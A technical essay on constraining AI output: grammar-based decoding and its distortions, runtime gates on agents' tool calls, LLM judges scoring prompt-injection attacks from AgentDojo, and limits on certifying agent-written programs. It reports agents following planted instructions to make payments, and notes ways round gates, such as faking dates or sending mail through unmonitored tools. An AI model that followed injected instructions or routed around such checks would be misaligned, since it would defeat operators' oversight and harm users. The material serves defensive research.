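At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. A checker then works out which tokens could still lead to a valid text. The decoding software masks all other tokens by setting their probabilities to zero, scales up the rest so that they add up to 1, and draws the next token.

Suppose an invoice asks for payment to B2, an account the bank hasn't approved:

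| Text so far | Model's probabilities | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | "I" 0.5, "pay" 0.3, "hold" 0.2 | "pay" 0.6, "hold" 0.4 |
| pay | "B2" 0.9, "A7" 0.08, "C3" 0.02 | "A7" 0.8, "C3" 0.2 |
| hold, pay A7 or pay C3 | end of text 1 | end of text 1 |

The first mask removes "I", which would begin a sentence of explanation, and the second removes B2. The payment program receives a valid command whatever probabilities the model assigns to the tokens.

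This guarantee covers only the form of a finished text. As *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) points out, it doesn't ensure that the text finishes or that its meaning is correct. A model writing JSON, a data format with nested brackets, can keep opening brackets until it runs out of tokens. In *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, Dang, Song and colleagues (2026) found that with a limit of 128 tokens, only about 95 per cent of JSON function calls generated with masking were valid. When they also masked every token that would leave too few tokens to complete a valid text, all the calls were valid. This stricter mask slowed generation by 10 per cent, compared with 8 per cent for the ordinary mask.

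### Automata, stacks and types

The checker for the bank's rule is a finite automaton, which tracks only which of a fixed number of states the text has reached. Regular expressions describe exactly the languages that finite automata can check. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how the Outlines library, released in 2023, prepares the automaton in advance, so the average work per token is constant.

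However, the automaton can be very large. Suppose the 20th token from the end must be a keyword. A deterministic automaton, which is in one state at a time, needs a separate state for each possible pattern of keywords in the last 20 tokens, or about a million states. Sun and Meel (2026) explain in *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs* that a nondeterministic automaton, which can be in several states at once, needs only about 20. A checker can track all the states such an automaton might be in, so masking remains practical.

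Context-free grammars can describe brackets nested to any depth, which finite automata can't check. A parser for such a grammar keeps the open brackets on a stack, and the mask depends on that stack. For example, the single token "}}" is allowed only if at least two braces are open. There are infinitely many possible stacks, so the software can't store a mask for each one. The obvious alternative is to test every token with the parser at every step, but current vocabularies have 128,000 tokens or more.

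Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification*, proved that for each token, a finite automaton can read the stack and decide whether the token is allowed. Their engine, PSC, merges these automata into one, so a single pass over the stack gives the whole mask. The table shows their measurements of the average time per mask, in microseconds, with the vocabulary of Llama 3:

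| Engine | JSON schemas | SQL | Java |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGrammar | 26,258 | 324,664 | 309,514 |
| GreatGramma | 8,556 | 20,955 | 21,403 |
| LLGuidance | 73 | 826 | 1,352 |
| PSC | 2.3 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

Computing the masks alone for a 500-token Java program would take XGrammar over two and a half minutes and PSC about a millisecond. But PSC first needs 28 seconds of preparation for an average JSON schema, which lists the permitted fields and their types, and 78 minutes and 255 gigabytes of memory for SQL. It also handles only deterministic grammars, for which the parser never has to track two readings at once.

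Long preparation is acceptable for a programming language, whose grammar rarely changes, but an AI agent may have a different set of tools for every request. *XGrammar-2* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes an engine designed for this case. The engine reuses parts of earlier grammars and computes most masks only when needed, which reduced preparation from over 1,000 milliseconds to about 10. Function calls took at most 6 per cent longer than without constraints. In this team's tests, the original XGrammar was fast and LLGuidance was slow, taking 250 to over 1,000 microseconds per token, so the ranking of engines seems to depend on the task and on who runs the test.

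Speed is no longer a strong objection to constraining generated text to ordinary JSON. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) measured a slowdown of 5 to 27 per cent from a JSON constraint on a current inference engine, after predicting that the constraint would at least halve the engine's output rate.

The next step up in expressiveness is to require a text to obey two context-free grammars at once. No algorithm can then decide in general whether a given beginning can still lead to a valid text, because it is undecidable whether two such grammars have any text in common.

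Programming languages also have rules that no context-free grammar can express, such as that a program must declare a variable before using it. A type checker for generated code has to determine whether an unfinished expression can still become one of the required type. Even in the simply typed lambda calculus, a minimal programming language, deciding whether any expression of a given type exists is PSPACE-complete, so practical checkers are partial. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025) builds automata for a typed language and describes the two ways they can err. An automaton that accepts every well-typed program and some others lets the model write any well-typed program, but also ill-typed ones. If the automaton accepts only well-typed programs, every finished program is well typed, but the model may be unable to write some well-typed programs.

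Some checks require running the code, which is too slow to do for every candidate token. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Loula, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) runs such checks only on text the model has already written, often just at the end of a statement. The checks rarely took more than about 30 milliseconds per token. A Python program that passes has run without errors on one test case, but it may still fail on other inputs.

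### How masking picks the wrong command

In the bank's example, masking produces "pay A7" 48 per cent of the time, "pay C3" 12 per cent and "hold" 40 per cent. Without masking, the model rarely produces either payment. Its probabilities for the three valid texts are 0.3 × 0.08 = 0.024, 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.006 and 0.2, which add up to 0.23. If we keep only the valid texts and preserve their proportions, "hold" gets 0.2/0.23, or 87 per cent. With masking, the bank therefore pays an account unrelated to the invoice 60 per cent of the time, instead of 13 per cent. Always taking the most probable permitted token is no better, since it produces "pay A7" every time.

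The mistake happens at the first token. "Pay" gets most of its probability from texts that continue with B2, but the mask blocks B2 only after "pay" has been chosen, when "hold" is no longer possible. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) proves that the correct method is to multiply each token's probability by the chance that the model, without the mask, would complete the text validly from there. This chance is 0.1 after "pay" and 1 after "hold", so the two tokens should have weights of 0.03 and 0.2.

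*AdapTrack* (2025) gives a general formula for the distortion. Masking divides a text's original probability by the total probability of the permitted tokens at each step. For "pay A7" these totals are 0.5 and 0.1, so masking raises its probability from 0.024 to 0.024/(0.5 × 0.1) = 0.48. A text's probability therefore rises by the largest factor when the model gave the permitted tokens little probability at the steps that produce it.

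The distortion has no upper limit. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a grammar that permits 00000 and every five-digit binary string starting with 1. If the model picks digits at random, each of the 17 valid strings should have probability 1/17, but masking gives 00000 a probability of ½. With 21 digits, the all-zero string would still get ½ instead of about one in a million.

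### Why exact sampling is hard

The simplest exact method, rejection sampling, lets the model write freely and discards invalid texts. In the bank's example, where a text is valid with probability 0.23, this takes about four attempts on average (1/0.23). If only one text in a million is valid, it takes a million attempts on average.

To avoid this, the software would have to compute the probability of a valid ending, which is a sum over all valid continuations. The same kind of sum makes probabilistic layers in classifiers hard to compute. If the model treats all texts of a given length as equally likely, the sum reduces to counting the valid ones. Sun and Meel point out that this counting is #P-complete for nondeterministic automata.

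With an arbitrary language model, it can be hard to compute the probability that the text satisfies even a trivial rule. Suppose a model writes random truth values for n variables, followed by "yes" if they satisfy a given formula and "no" otherwise. The rule is that the text must end in "yes". The probability of a valid ending is the share of truth assignments that satisfy the formula. Computing it is #P-hard, and even deciding whether it is zero is NP-hard. Masking enforces this rule easily, because it forces the model to write "yes" whatever the truth values are.

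### Correcting the distortion

In 2024, Park and colleagues proposed a method called ASAp, or grammar-aligned decoding, which uses the invalid continuations found in earlier samples to adjust later ones. After generating one text that begins with "pay", it would record that 90 per cent of the probability after "pay" leads to an invalid command, and would choose "pay" less often from then on. With enough samples, its estimates approach the correct probabilities.

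This can take too long to be useful. Özgü and colleagues gave ASAp 100 samples on each of 14 small grammars. On 11 of them, its distribution was further from the correct one than that of plain masking, and it took 16.6 seconds per text, compared with 3.0 for masking. On a full SQL grammar, it took 84 minutes to produce a single text. Their own method trains a small statistical model on 1,000 texts that the language model generated without grammar constraints. The small model estimates the chance of a valid ending from the parser's current state and the candidate token. This method came closer to the correct distribution than masking on 12 of the 14 grammars and was no slower. The estimate has no error bound, but the mask still guarantees valid syntax.

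*Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (2024) introduced Ctrl-G, which calculates the chance of a valid ending with a simpler model in place of the language model. This simpler model is a hidden Markov model trained on text the language model generated. It has a fixed number of hidden states, and its next token depends only on the current state. A program can therefore work backwards from the end of the text and compute the chance of a valid ending for every combination of hidden state, automaton state and number of tokens left. The language model still proposes the tokens, and Ctrl-G uses these chances to adjust their probabilities.

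Ctrl-G needs a deterministic automaton, which may be exponentially large. Sun and Meel's method, NFA-LM, works directly on nondeterministic automata by estimating the sums from random samples. Counting exactly is hard for these automata, but a fast randomised algorithm can approximate the count to any desired accuracy. Sun and Meel tested 500 rules that are difficult for deterministic automata, such as "some keyword occurs on both sides of the word 'and'", with a limit of 256 seconds per text. The table shows the results for the small model Gemma-4-E2B. Another language model graded the quality of the valid texts from 1 to 4.

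| Method | Valid texts within the limit | Average time | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 45% | 1.0 s | 2.70 |
| Masking (XGrammar) | 100% | 2.5 s | 1.84 |
| Ctrl-G | 43% | 155.6 s | 2.71 |
| NFA-LM | 100% | 28.5 s | 2.48 |

In one case, masking produced a good sentence about an actress who curls her hair, then repeated the word "end" dozens of times, and finally added "and uses", which satisfied the rule just before the length limit. NFA-LM worked the second "uses" into an ordinary sentence. But NFA-LM's error bound is relative to the hidden Markov model, and nothing bounds the difference between that model and the language model.

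*Tractable Hierarchical Control of Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) extends the approach to deterministic parsers with a stack. A polynomial-time approximation for arbitrary context-free grammars has existed since 2026, but Sun and Meel note that its running time grows with the 57th power of the text's length.

Sequential Monte Carlo writes several drafts in parallel with ordinary masking, without needing a substitute model, and gives each draft a weight. At every step, the program multiplies a draft's weight by the total probability the model gave the permitted tokens. From time to time it drops drafts with low weights and copies those with high ones. With ten drafts in the bank's example, about six would begin with "pay" and four with "hold". At the second token, the "pay" drafts keep a tenth of their weight, so together they have 0.6/4.6, or 13 per cent, of the total weight, which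 is the correct share. With few drafts, the result is approximate.

Loula and colleagues measured what each part of this method contributes. When a model translated questions into SQL, its accuracy was 53.1 per cent without constraints, 55.9 with masking, 59.7 with masking and weights, and 62.0 with the full method, which also checks that each column belongs to the right table. In a task about formal planning goals, correcting the distortion made no significant difference, but adding a simulation of the plan helped raise accuracy from about 8 to 42 per cent. They concluded that the distortion may be less severe in such tasks than in ordinary prose. Dang and colleagues combined sequential Monte Carlo with a hidden Markov model and gained about two percentage points on function calls, but generation was three to ten times slower.

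These modest gains come from tasks in which the model already gives valid output most of the probability, so the mask rarely changes the distribution much. A grammar used as a safety measure matters most when the model gives forbidden output a high probability, and the distortion can then be large. A low total probability for the permitted tokens is a useful warning sign. When it falls to 0.1, as it does after "pay", the bank could stop and ask an employee instead of forcing a choice.

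### Room to reason

In 2024, Tam and colleagues reported that strict output formats can make language models reason worse. *CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation from complexity theory. If a grammar permits only "yes" or "no", the model must answer with its first token, and a transformer with a fixed number of layers can do only a limited kind of computation before that token. For example, if two particular complexity classes are different, as most theorists believe, it can't decide for every directed graph whether a path leads from one point to another. This limit no longer applies if the model may write intermediate steps first.

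CRANE remedies this by constraining only the answer. The model reasons freely until it writes an opening marker, and the grammar then applies until the closing marker. Banerjee and colleagues tested nine models on word problems whose answers are formulas. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for three of the models.

| Model | Answer only | Answer only, masked | Free reasoning and answer | CRANE |
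|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27 | 29 | 29 | 38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21 | 26 | 30 | 33 |
| QwQ-32B | 37 | 38 | 43 | 46 |

When models answered without reasoning, masking did almost no harm on any of the nine models and usually helped slightly, so being unable to reason first explains the loss better than the mask does. A second experiment, on translating English into logic, supports this. Its grammar allowed reasoning inside comments, and masked output was more accurate than unmasked output for all three models tested.

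*Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) questions the size of these numbers. It reports 59 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B with its own method, which also constrains the output only after free reasoning. It argues that CRANE's 33 per cent is implausibly low because a similar model reaches 70 per cent on the original word problems. That comparison may be unfair, since the original problems ask for a number and CRANE's ask for a formula. The two papers disagree about how well CRANE works, but both favour letting the model reason before the constraint applies.

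Grammars can also improve results considerably when a model struggles with the format. In PSC's tests, a schema raised the share of correct JSON answers from 56 to 69 per cent for a model with a billion parameters, and from 28 to 57 per cent for one with 270 million. *GrammarRL* (2026) trains the model with the grammar in force, so that it learns to choose well among the permitted tokens.

### Valid commands that do harm

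The bank's grammar prevents the model from paying B2, but it allows "pay A7" even if the bank owes A7 nothing. Whether a payment is harmful depends on facts outside the command, such as the invoice's contents and whether it is genuine. The bank could tighten the grammar for each invoice to permit only the account on record for that supplier. Someone would still have to supply the right account, and the grammar can't detect a forged invoice.

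Richer output languages leave more room for harm. A JSON schema can require an answer to have a text field called "advice", but even dangerous advice fits, because safety depends on a text's overall meaning, as *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025) notes. In SQL, the bank could remove the command that deletes records, but the command that corrects one customer's balance can also set every balance to zero. To check a rule that covers several commands, such as "no more than three payments a day", the checker also needs a record of what the agent has already done.

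## A gate on an agent's tool calls

An AI agent acts by proposing tool calls, such as "transfer 60 to Ana", which other software carries out. A gate between the agent and that software allows, blocks or replaces each call before it takes effect. The gate can keep a record of what the agent has already done, so unlike a grammar for single commands, it can enforce rules about a sequence of actions.

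Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, uses the example of an assistant that handles a user's email and payments under three policies:

- Privacy rule: never email personal data to anyone who isn't on an approved list.
- Cap rule: never transfer more than a fixed total to any one recipient in a day.
- Revocation rule: send nothing more once the user has revoked access.

For the revocation rule, the gate has to remember only whether the user has revoked access. For the cap rule, it keeps a running total for each recipient and day. With a limit of 100, it works like this:

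| Proposed transfer | Total before | Total if allowed | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to Ana | 0 | 60 | Allow |
| 30 to Ana | 60 | 90 | Allow |
| 20 to Ana | 90 | 110 | Block |
| 10 to Ana | 90 | 100 | Allow |
| 20 to Ben | 0 | 20 | Allow |

The blocked transfer doesn't count towards Ana's total, because the money never moved. The date has to come from a clock that the agent can't influence. Otherwise the agent could label a transfer with tomorrow's date, and the total would start again from zero.

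### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider (2000) showed in *Enforceable Security Policies* that any rule one can enforce by watching a program run and stopping it just before it breaks the rule is a safety property. A monitor observes only one run, so the rule must apply to each run separately. The monitor can't observe future steps, so it must stop a run that has broken the rule so far, even if later steps might have corrected the violation. It must also reject a bad run after finitely many steps. A rule that meets these three conditions is a safety property.

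One of Schneider's examples forbids a program from sending messages after it reads a file. Its monitor is an automaton with two states, "no file read yet" and "file read", and the second state has no transition for sending. The revocation rule has the same structure.

Non-interference, the rule that a secret never affects the output, fails the first condition because checking it requires comparing different runs. A monitor can only enforce a stricter rule, such as never sending anything after reading the secret. That rule also blocks harmless messages.

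A monitor can't enforce some safety properties either. Schneider's example is that nobody waits longer than a given number of seconds for a resource. A monitor can stop the program, but it can't stop time from passing. The same applies to the ten-day deadline that turned "every applicant eventually gets an answer" into a safety property. A monitor can detect a missed deadline, but it can't produce an answer by blocking other actions.

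Schneider also warned that a rule about sending covers only the kinds of sending its author has identified. If the assistant can run arbitrary commands on a computer, it may be able to send email without the email tool, and a gate that checks only that tool won't detect the email.

*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) describes monitors that can do more than stop a program. An edit automaton can also suppress or insert an action and let the program continue. It can therefore hold an action back and release it later, which lets it enforce some rules that aren't safety properties.

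In *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms*, Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider (2006) compared monitors with checking whole programs in advance and with rewriting programs so that they can't break the rule. They also corrected Schneider's result. His class of rules is only an upper limit, because it includes some that no monitor has the computational power to enforce.

The rule "never email anyone a program that would delete a file" is violated at a definite moment, when the email goes out. Before then, the monitor could run a copy of the program and would eventually detect any deletion. But if the program keeps running without deleting anything, the monitor may never be able to approve the email. Hamlen and colleagues showed that the rules a monitor can actually enforce are those in Schneider's class that a program rewriter can also enforce.

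### Why "every payment is eventually confirmed" fails

Ray's gate differs from both kinds of monitor. It blocks single actions and lets the agent carry on, but it must decide about each action immediately, and an action that it allows is irreversible. Ray requires two things of it:

- Soundness: whatever the agent proposes, the actions that take effect never break the policy.
- Transparency: if the agent's proposals obey the policy, the gate never blocks or changes any of them.

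Either is easy to achieve alone, by blocking everything or by allowing everything. Ray proved that, if at least one course of action obeys the policy, a gate can achieve both exactly when the policy is a safety property and the gate can recognise good histories, meaning those that don't yet contain a violation. The gate then blocks every action that would turn a good history into a bad one.

The rule "every payment is eventually confirmed" illustrates why the policy has to be a safety property. Suppose one agent proposes a payment and then a confirmation. This obeys the rule, so a transparent gate must allow the payment. A second agent proposes the same payment but never confirms it. The history before the payment is the same in both cases, so the gate allows the second payment too. The second agent then breaks the rule, and nobody can reverse the payment. Deciding at random doesn't help,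 and neither does replacing the payment with another action.

An edit automaton can enforce this rule by holding each payment until its confirmation arrives and then releasing both. That works only if the payment can wait and the agent doesn't need a receipt to continue.

A gate could come closer to enforcing the rule by blocking everything except the confirmation once a payment has gone through. Schneider describes an automaton of this kind for a seller, who may do nothing after receiving a payment except provide the service. But the seller can still do nothing at all. It is usually better to require a confirmation before each payment instead. This requirement is a safety property, and company policies often already take this form.

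### Languages for writing the rules

The second condition in Ray's theorem depends on the language of the rules. An automaton with a fixed number of states can't keep a total for every possible recipient. Ray therefore adds registers, which store data such as a name, and a separate set of counters for each recipient.

Systems for real agents use a variety of languages. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, compare their own system with several others:

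| System | Form of the rules | What happens at each call |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | Triggers and conditions in a special-purpose language | The system evaluates the conditions |
| Progent | Conditions on tool names and arguments | The system compares the call with the rules |
| FORGE | Datalog, a logical query language, applied to a record of which events led to which | A monitor evaluates the queries |
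| VeriGuard | Python functions that a verifier has checked in advance | A language model fills in the arguments and the function runs |
| NOMOS | Conditions from a fixed list, attached to tools | The gate looks up recorded facts, which takes microseconds |

Another approach writes the rules as logical constraints and runs a solver at every call.

A gate only has to process one action at a time, which is usually quick. Someone writing a policy may also want to know, for example, whether it can ever block anything, since a policy that can't probably contains a mistake. Ray calls such a policy trivial and shows that recognising trivial policies can be much harder than enforcing a policy.

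The problem is undecidable if the language has two counters that can go up and down and that rules can test for zero. A machine with two such counters can carry out any computation. Ray's proof turns the machine into a policy that forbids only halting, and each action of the agent executes one of the machine's instructions. The policy can block something exactly when the machine halts, which no algorithm can decide in general. The gate can still enforce the policy easily, because it executes only one instruction per action.

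Caps and revocations avoid this difficulty because their totals never go down. With a cap of 100 and whole-number amounts, the analysis has to distinguish only 102 values, which are 0 to 100 and "over 100". Recipients' totals don't affect one another, so if the cap can ever block a transfer, it can do so when there is only one recipient. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of counters, but the problem is in PSPACE because a search has to store only the current combination and the number of steps so far.

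A small addition can remove this guarantee. Suppose the user also wants the assistant never to pay out more than has come in. Both totals only increase, but their difference can decrease. Ray points out that a language whose rules can compare counters can therefore regain the full power of counters that decrease. This one rule may still be easy to analyze, since the undecidability applies to the language as a whole.

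I would rather say it plainly for the person choosing a language: the comparison is worth having.

 If the analysis gives no answer, someone has to review the rules by hand, whereas without the rule the assistant can overdraw the account.

### Whether an email contains personal data

Ray's theorem assumes that the gate can determine whether each condition in a rule is true. For the cap and revocation rules, the record of past actions is enough. Whether an email contains personal data depends on what the text means, so the gate needs a judge, usually a language model, to give each email a risk score. The gate blocks emails whose scores reach a threshold. A lower threshold means fewer misses (forbidden emails that get through) but more false blocks (permitted emails that are stopped). The information available about the email determines the best possible trade-off between these two errors.

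Ray tested 23 judges on 97 ordinary user requests and 35 attackers' goals from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents come across malicious instructions in the material they read. Depending on the judge, a randomly chosen attacker's goal scored higher than a randomly chosen user request 66 to 86 per cent of the time. Guessing would achieve 50 per cent, and a perfect judge 100 per cent. Larger models weren't consistently better.

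Ray then set thresholds for a chosen miss rate on half of the examples and tested them on the other half. For a target of 5 per cent, every judge's threshold blocked everything. This reflects the small number of examples more than the quality of the judges. The method picks its threshold from the ranked scores of known violations and needs at least 19 violations for a 5 per cent target, but half of the data contained only 17 or 18.

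With a target miss rate of 10 per cent, Gemma-2-9B, one of the better judges, missed 1 per cent of the attackers' goals but blocked 78 per cent of the ordinary requests. A target for a whole task requires a stricter limit on each call. If a task has 20 tool calls and the chance of any miss must stay below 5 per cent, the simplest method allows each call a 0.25 per cent chance, which requires at least 399 known violations for calibration. Ray shows that calibrating on whole tasks avoids dividing the target among calls, but this requires a representative collection of tasks.

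These judges were given only the instruction, not its source, which often determines whether the instruction is legitimate. In another experiment, Ray made 123 pairs of identical tool calls, with the instruction coming from the user in one version and from an untrusted document in the other. A judge with 7 billion parameters gave the unauthorised version the higher score in 116 pairs. A judge with 3 billion did so in only 15 and gave both versions the same score in the other 108.

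On a separate set of 60 tool calls, the 7-billion-parameter judge missed 6.4 per cent of violations at the 10 per cent target, with only 3 per cent false blocks. The privacy rule's rate of false blocks therefore depends heavily on the judge and the material, and an operator would have to measure it on emails like its own. Such measurements are also reliable only if nobody is trying to mislead the judge.

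Even good measurements on recorded calls don't show how the agent will behave once the gate starts blocking. One agent might give up after a block, while another might try a different forbidden action. To test this, Ray ran an agent on 949 AgentDojo tasks with planted instructions, without a gate and with two different ones:

| Gate | Calls blocked | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
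| None | 0% | 4.7% | 25.4% |
| 7-billion-parameter judge | 12% | 3.2% | 24.3% |
| 3-billion-parameter judge | 78% | 0.4% | 18.0% |

The smaller judge prevented most attacks by blocking most calls. In the office tasks, where no attack succeeded even without a gate, it blocked 85 per cent of calls and reduced the completion rate from 26.4 to 16.3 per cent. The larger judge's effect on attacks wasn't statistically significant. When Ray repeated 389 of the tasks, five attacks succeeded only with the smaller judge's gate, because a blocked call had led the agent to act differently.

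### Hand-written gates for an airline

Many company rules can be checked without a judge, because the company's records show whether an action is permitted. Researchers often test such rules on τ²-bench, in which an agent serves simulated customers under a written policy. In its airline tasks, the tools carry out any well-formed request, even one the policy forbids. The benchmark then checks whether the final database is correct.

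In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) found that 78 per cent of a small model's failures on these tasks were silent, meaning that the database was wrong but no tool had reported an error. They hand-wrote four gates that block ineligible cancellations, incorrect baggage charges, changes to the number of passengers, and changes to records that the agent hasn't read.

| Agent | Tasks completed without gates | With gates |
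|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| gpt-4o-mini, repeated with three times as many runs | 30.8% | 43.1% |
| gpt-5.2 | 61.2% | 71.6% |

The result for gpt-5.2 comes from a single set of runs. For gpt-4o-mini, most of the gain came from the 26 tasks in which a gate blocked something, where the completion rate rose from 13.8 to 33.1 per cent. The cancellation gate accounted for almost all of this gain, and all 161 of its blocks were correct. Only 5 per cent of another gate's blocks were correct, so a rule written in exact code can still represent the policy poorly. The gates added little in the benchmark's retail tasks, where the tools already reject many forbidden changes.

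If one of these gates crashes, the call goes through. That is reasonable in a study of task completion, but a gate for the cap rule should block the call instead.

### From a policy document to a gate

NOMOS uses a language model to turn the policy document into rules, so nobody has to write each gate by hand. The finished gate runs without a language model. Each rule blocks certain tools either while a condition holds or until it does. The conditions come from a fixed list of 34 that people wrote for three τ²-bench domains.

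The extracted rules often didn't work. The model turned the instruction to authenticate customers first into a rule that blocked every tool, including the authentication tools, until the customer was authenticated, so no conversation could have continued. Other rules referred to information that a tool never receives. Yu and colleagues found such defects in 29 of 79 candidate rules for the airline and 7 of 53 for the retailer. In a test without any checks, 8 of the 14 airline rules the model produced could never have worked.

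Because the language is limited, a program can find these defects by comparing lists of names, without a solver. But it looks at one rule at a time, so it misses two rules that each block the tool the other requires first. It also can't check whether a rule matches the policy's meaning. For a telephone company, the instruction to check that a bill is overdue before requesting payment became a ban on requesting payment while a bill is overdue. Yu and colleagues caught this by replaying recorded conversations. The rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in conversations that had ended successfully.

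They then measured violations with a separate set of hand-written rules. They counted every call to a tool that changes records, unless the gate had refused it, even if the tool itself then rejected the call:

| Agent and tasks | Gate | Calls counted | Violations | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, airline | No | 413 | 86.9% | 22.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, airline | Yes | 28 | 7.1% | 46.8% |
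| gemma-4-26B, airline | No | 353 | 66.3% | 39.2% |
| gemma-4-26B, airline | Yes | 116 | 2.6% | 47.6% |
| gemma-4-26B, retail | No | 611 | 30.8% | 52.4% |
| gemma-4-26B, retail | Yes | 582 | 6.9% | 50.2% |

With Llama, the gate refused 250 attempts over 250 runs, and the completion rate doubled. The share of tasks that the agent completed in all five tries rose from 14 to 44 per cent. But 117 runs succeeded and the gate allowed only 28 calls, so the agent changed nothing in at least 89 of the successful runs, where the correct outcome was to leave the database alone. With a gate that refused every change, the agent would therefore have completed at least 35.6 per cent of the runs, more than it did without a gate.

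The retail results are better evidence that a gate can prevent violations without stopping the agent from doing its work. Almost as many calls reached the tools with the gate as without it, far fewer of them broke the rules, and the small drop in completed tasks wasn't statistically significant.

The violation rates also depend on how one reads the policy. Many violations were calls without the customer's confirmation, and the hand-written rules require a separate "yes" for each change. If one "yes" may cover several announced changes, gemma's airline violation rate without the gate falls from 66.3 to 36.8 per cent. The rates exclude violations of policy clauses that the hand-written rules leave out.

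### What the rules leave out

Yu and colleagues also wrote policies for AgentDojo and compiled them into gates. A central rule lets the agent change or contact only what the user has named. When there were no attacks, the gate reduced the completion rate on the travel tasks only from 75 to 70 per cent. On the tasks in Slack, a workplace messaging service, the rate fell from 90.5 to 14.3 per cent, because the agent often has to act on names and links that it finds while reading rather than in the user's request.

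The banking rule is looser because it also allows payments to anyone in the account's transaction history. No payment reached an attacker's account, but in 11 of 140 runs the Llama agent followed planted instructions to pay people already in the history, for a total of $41,250. The gate applied its rule correctly in allowing these payments. To block them, it would have to check whether the user had asked for each one, which depends on the conversation.

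*Think Before You Act* (2026) describes a gate in which code checks dates, amounts and other recorded facts, while a judge answers questions about the conversation, such as whether the user asked for the change. The gate treats an answer as "no" only if the judge gives "yes" a probability of 5 per cent or less. On the airline tasks, the share of tasks completed in all three tries rose for four of six agents and fell for two.

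This gate sends a rejected call back to the agent at most twice, then lets the next proposal through unchecked so that it can't block the agent forever. It therefore can't guarantee that the agent follows any rule, even one that code can check exactly. For the cap rule, a gate can safely keep rejecting transfers, because a blocked transfer never adds to the total.

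## Judging programs before they run

One of the bank's four rules was that no program written by its AI system ever sends customer data out. A monitor can block the sending as it happens, but the bank may want a verdict before a program starts, for instance because stopping a payment run halfway would leave the accounts inconsistent. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) studies this situation, in which an assistant submits a program and a gatekeeper must decide from the code whether it may run. The gatekeeper knows the exact rules and may study the code, or test it in isolation, for as long as necessary.

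### Rice's theorem

In his 1951 doctoral dissertation, Henry Gordon Rice proved that no algorithm can decide any non-trivial property of what programs do. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. The theorem is about behaviour, so it doesn't apply to properties of a program's text. An algorithm can easily check whether the code contains the command "send", but a program that contains the command may never run it.

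The proof relies on Turing's result that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it ever stops. For any program X, we can write a new program that first runs X with all its effects hidden, then sends out the customer list. The new program breaks the data rule if and only if X stops. An algorithm that decided the data rule for all programs would therefore also decide whether X stops.

Rice's theorem does not rule out a gatekeeper that does half of the job, for example by eventually approving every safe program but never reaching a verdict on some unsafe ones. Pérez-Acle therefore treats approval and rejection separately. He calls a class of programs confirmable if some procedure eventually accepts every program in the class and never accepts any other. Equivalently, every program in the class must have a certificate. If the allowed programs and the forbidden programs were both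 confirmable, the gatekeeper could decide whether any program follows the rule by searching for both kinds of certificate at once, as with the controller loops.

### Solve this puzzle, then open the safe

Pérez-Acle considers three rules:

- Safety: the program never performs a forbidden act, such as opening the safe.
- Confidentiality: the program publishes the same report whichever of two secret memos it receives.
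- Response: every customer eventually gets an answer.

The number of steps a program takes to open the safe is a simple certificate that it violates the safety rule. The gatekeeper checks the certificate by running the program in isolation for that many steps and observing whether the safe opens.

Compliance, however, cannot always be certified. Suppose a program must not open a safe, but its instructions are "solve this puzzle, then open the safe", and it searches forever if the puzzle has no solution. The program complies exactly when the puzzle is unsolvable. If every compliant program had a certificate, every unsolvable puzzle would have one too, and the same double search would decide whether any given program stops, which no method can do. Alfonseca and colleagues used this construction in 2021 to argue that nobody can guarantee the containment of a superintelligent AI.

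The puzzle can be a famous one, such as Goldbach's conjecture, which was open when Pérez-Acle wrote. It states that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. His example program goes through these numbers in order and opens the safe if it finds one that isn't. The program is a few lines long and easy to read, and it passed every test he gave it, up to a million steps. A control program that looked for a square of at least one million failed at step 1,001. A proof of the conjecture would also be a certificate for the Goldbach program, but there would always be other puzzles to build a program around.

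With the other two rules, some violations can't be confirmed either:

| Rule | Can violations be confirmed? | Can compliance be confirmed? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Yes | No |
| Confidentiality | No | No |
| Response | No | No |

Some leaks are easy to prove. If the report's third word is "yes" with one memo and "no" with the other, two short runs are enough. Leaks through silence are harder to prove. Suppose a program publishes "done" immediately when it receives memo A, but tries to solve the puzzle first when it receives memo B. If the puzzle has no solution, the report for memo B stays empty forever, which gives away the memo. The gatekeeper can never confirm this by waiting, because a silent program may just be slow. The gatekeeper can't always confirm compliance either, for the same reason as with the safe. A program that publishes the memo only after solving the puzzle complies exactly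 when there is no solution. A ReLU network avoids this problem because it always finishes, so a single pair of inputs can prove that a secret affects its output.

For the response rule, the program "solve the puzzle, then answer" leaves every customer waiting if there is no solution, and again no finite wait can establish that. To show that compliance can't be confirmed, Pérez-Acle uses a program that numbers its customers. For customer n, it works on the puzzle for n steps, then answers if the puzzle is still unsolved and hangs otherwise. If there is no solution, every customer gets an answer, but if the solution takes 1,000 steps, only customers 0 to 999 do. Compliance can't be confirmed by counting answers, because the next customer may not get one.

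The rules again differ by a quantifier alternation. The safety rule requires the safe to be closed at every step. The response rule requires that for every customer there is a step by which the answer has arrived, and the confidentiality rule has the same pattern. The response and confidentiality rules are therefore one level higher in the arithmetical hierarchy, which grades undecidable problems much as the polynomial hierarchy grades decidable ones. Even a gatekeeper that could look up whether any ordinary program stops could decide only the safety rule.

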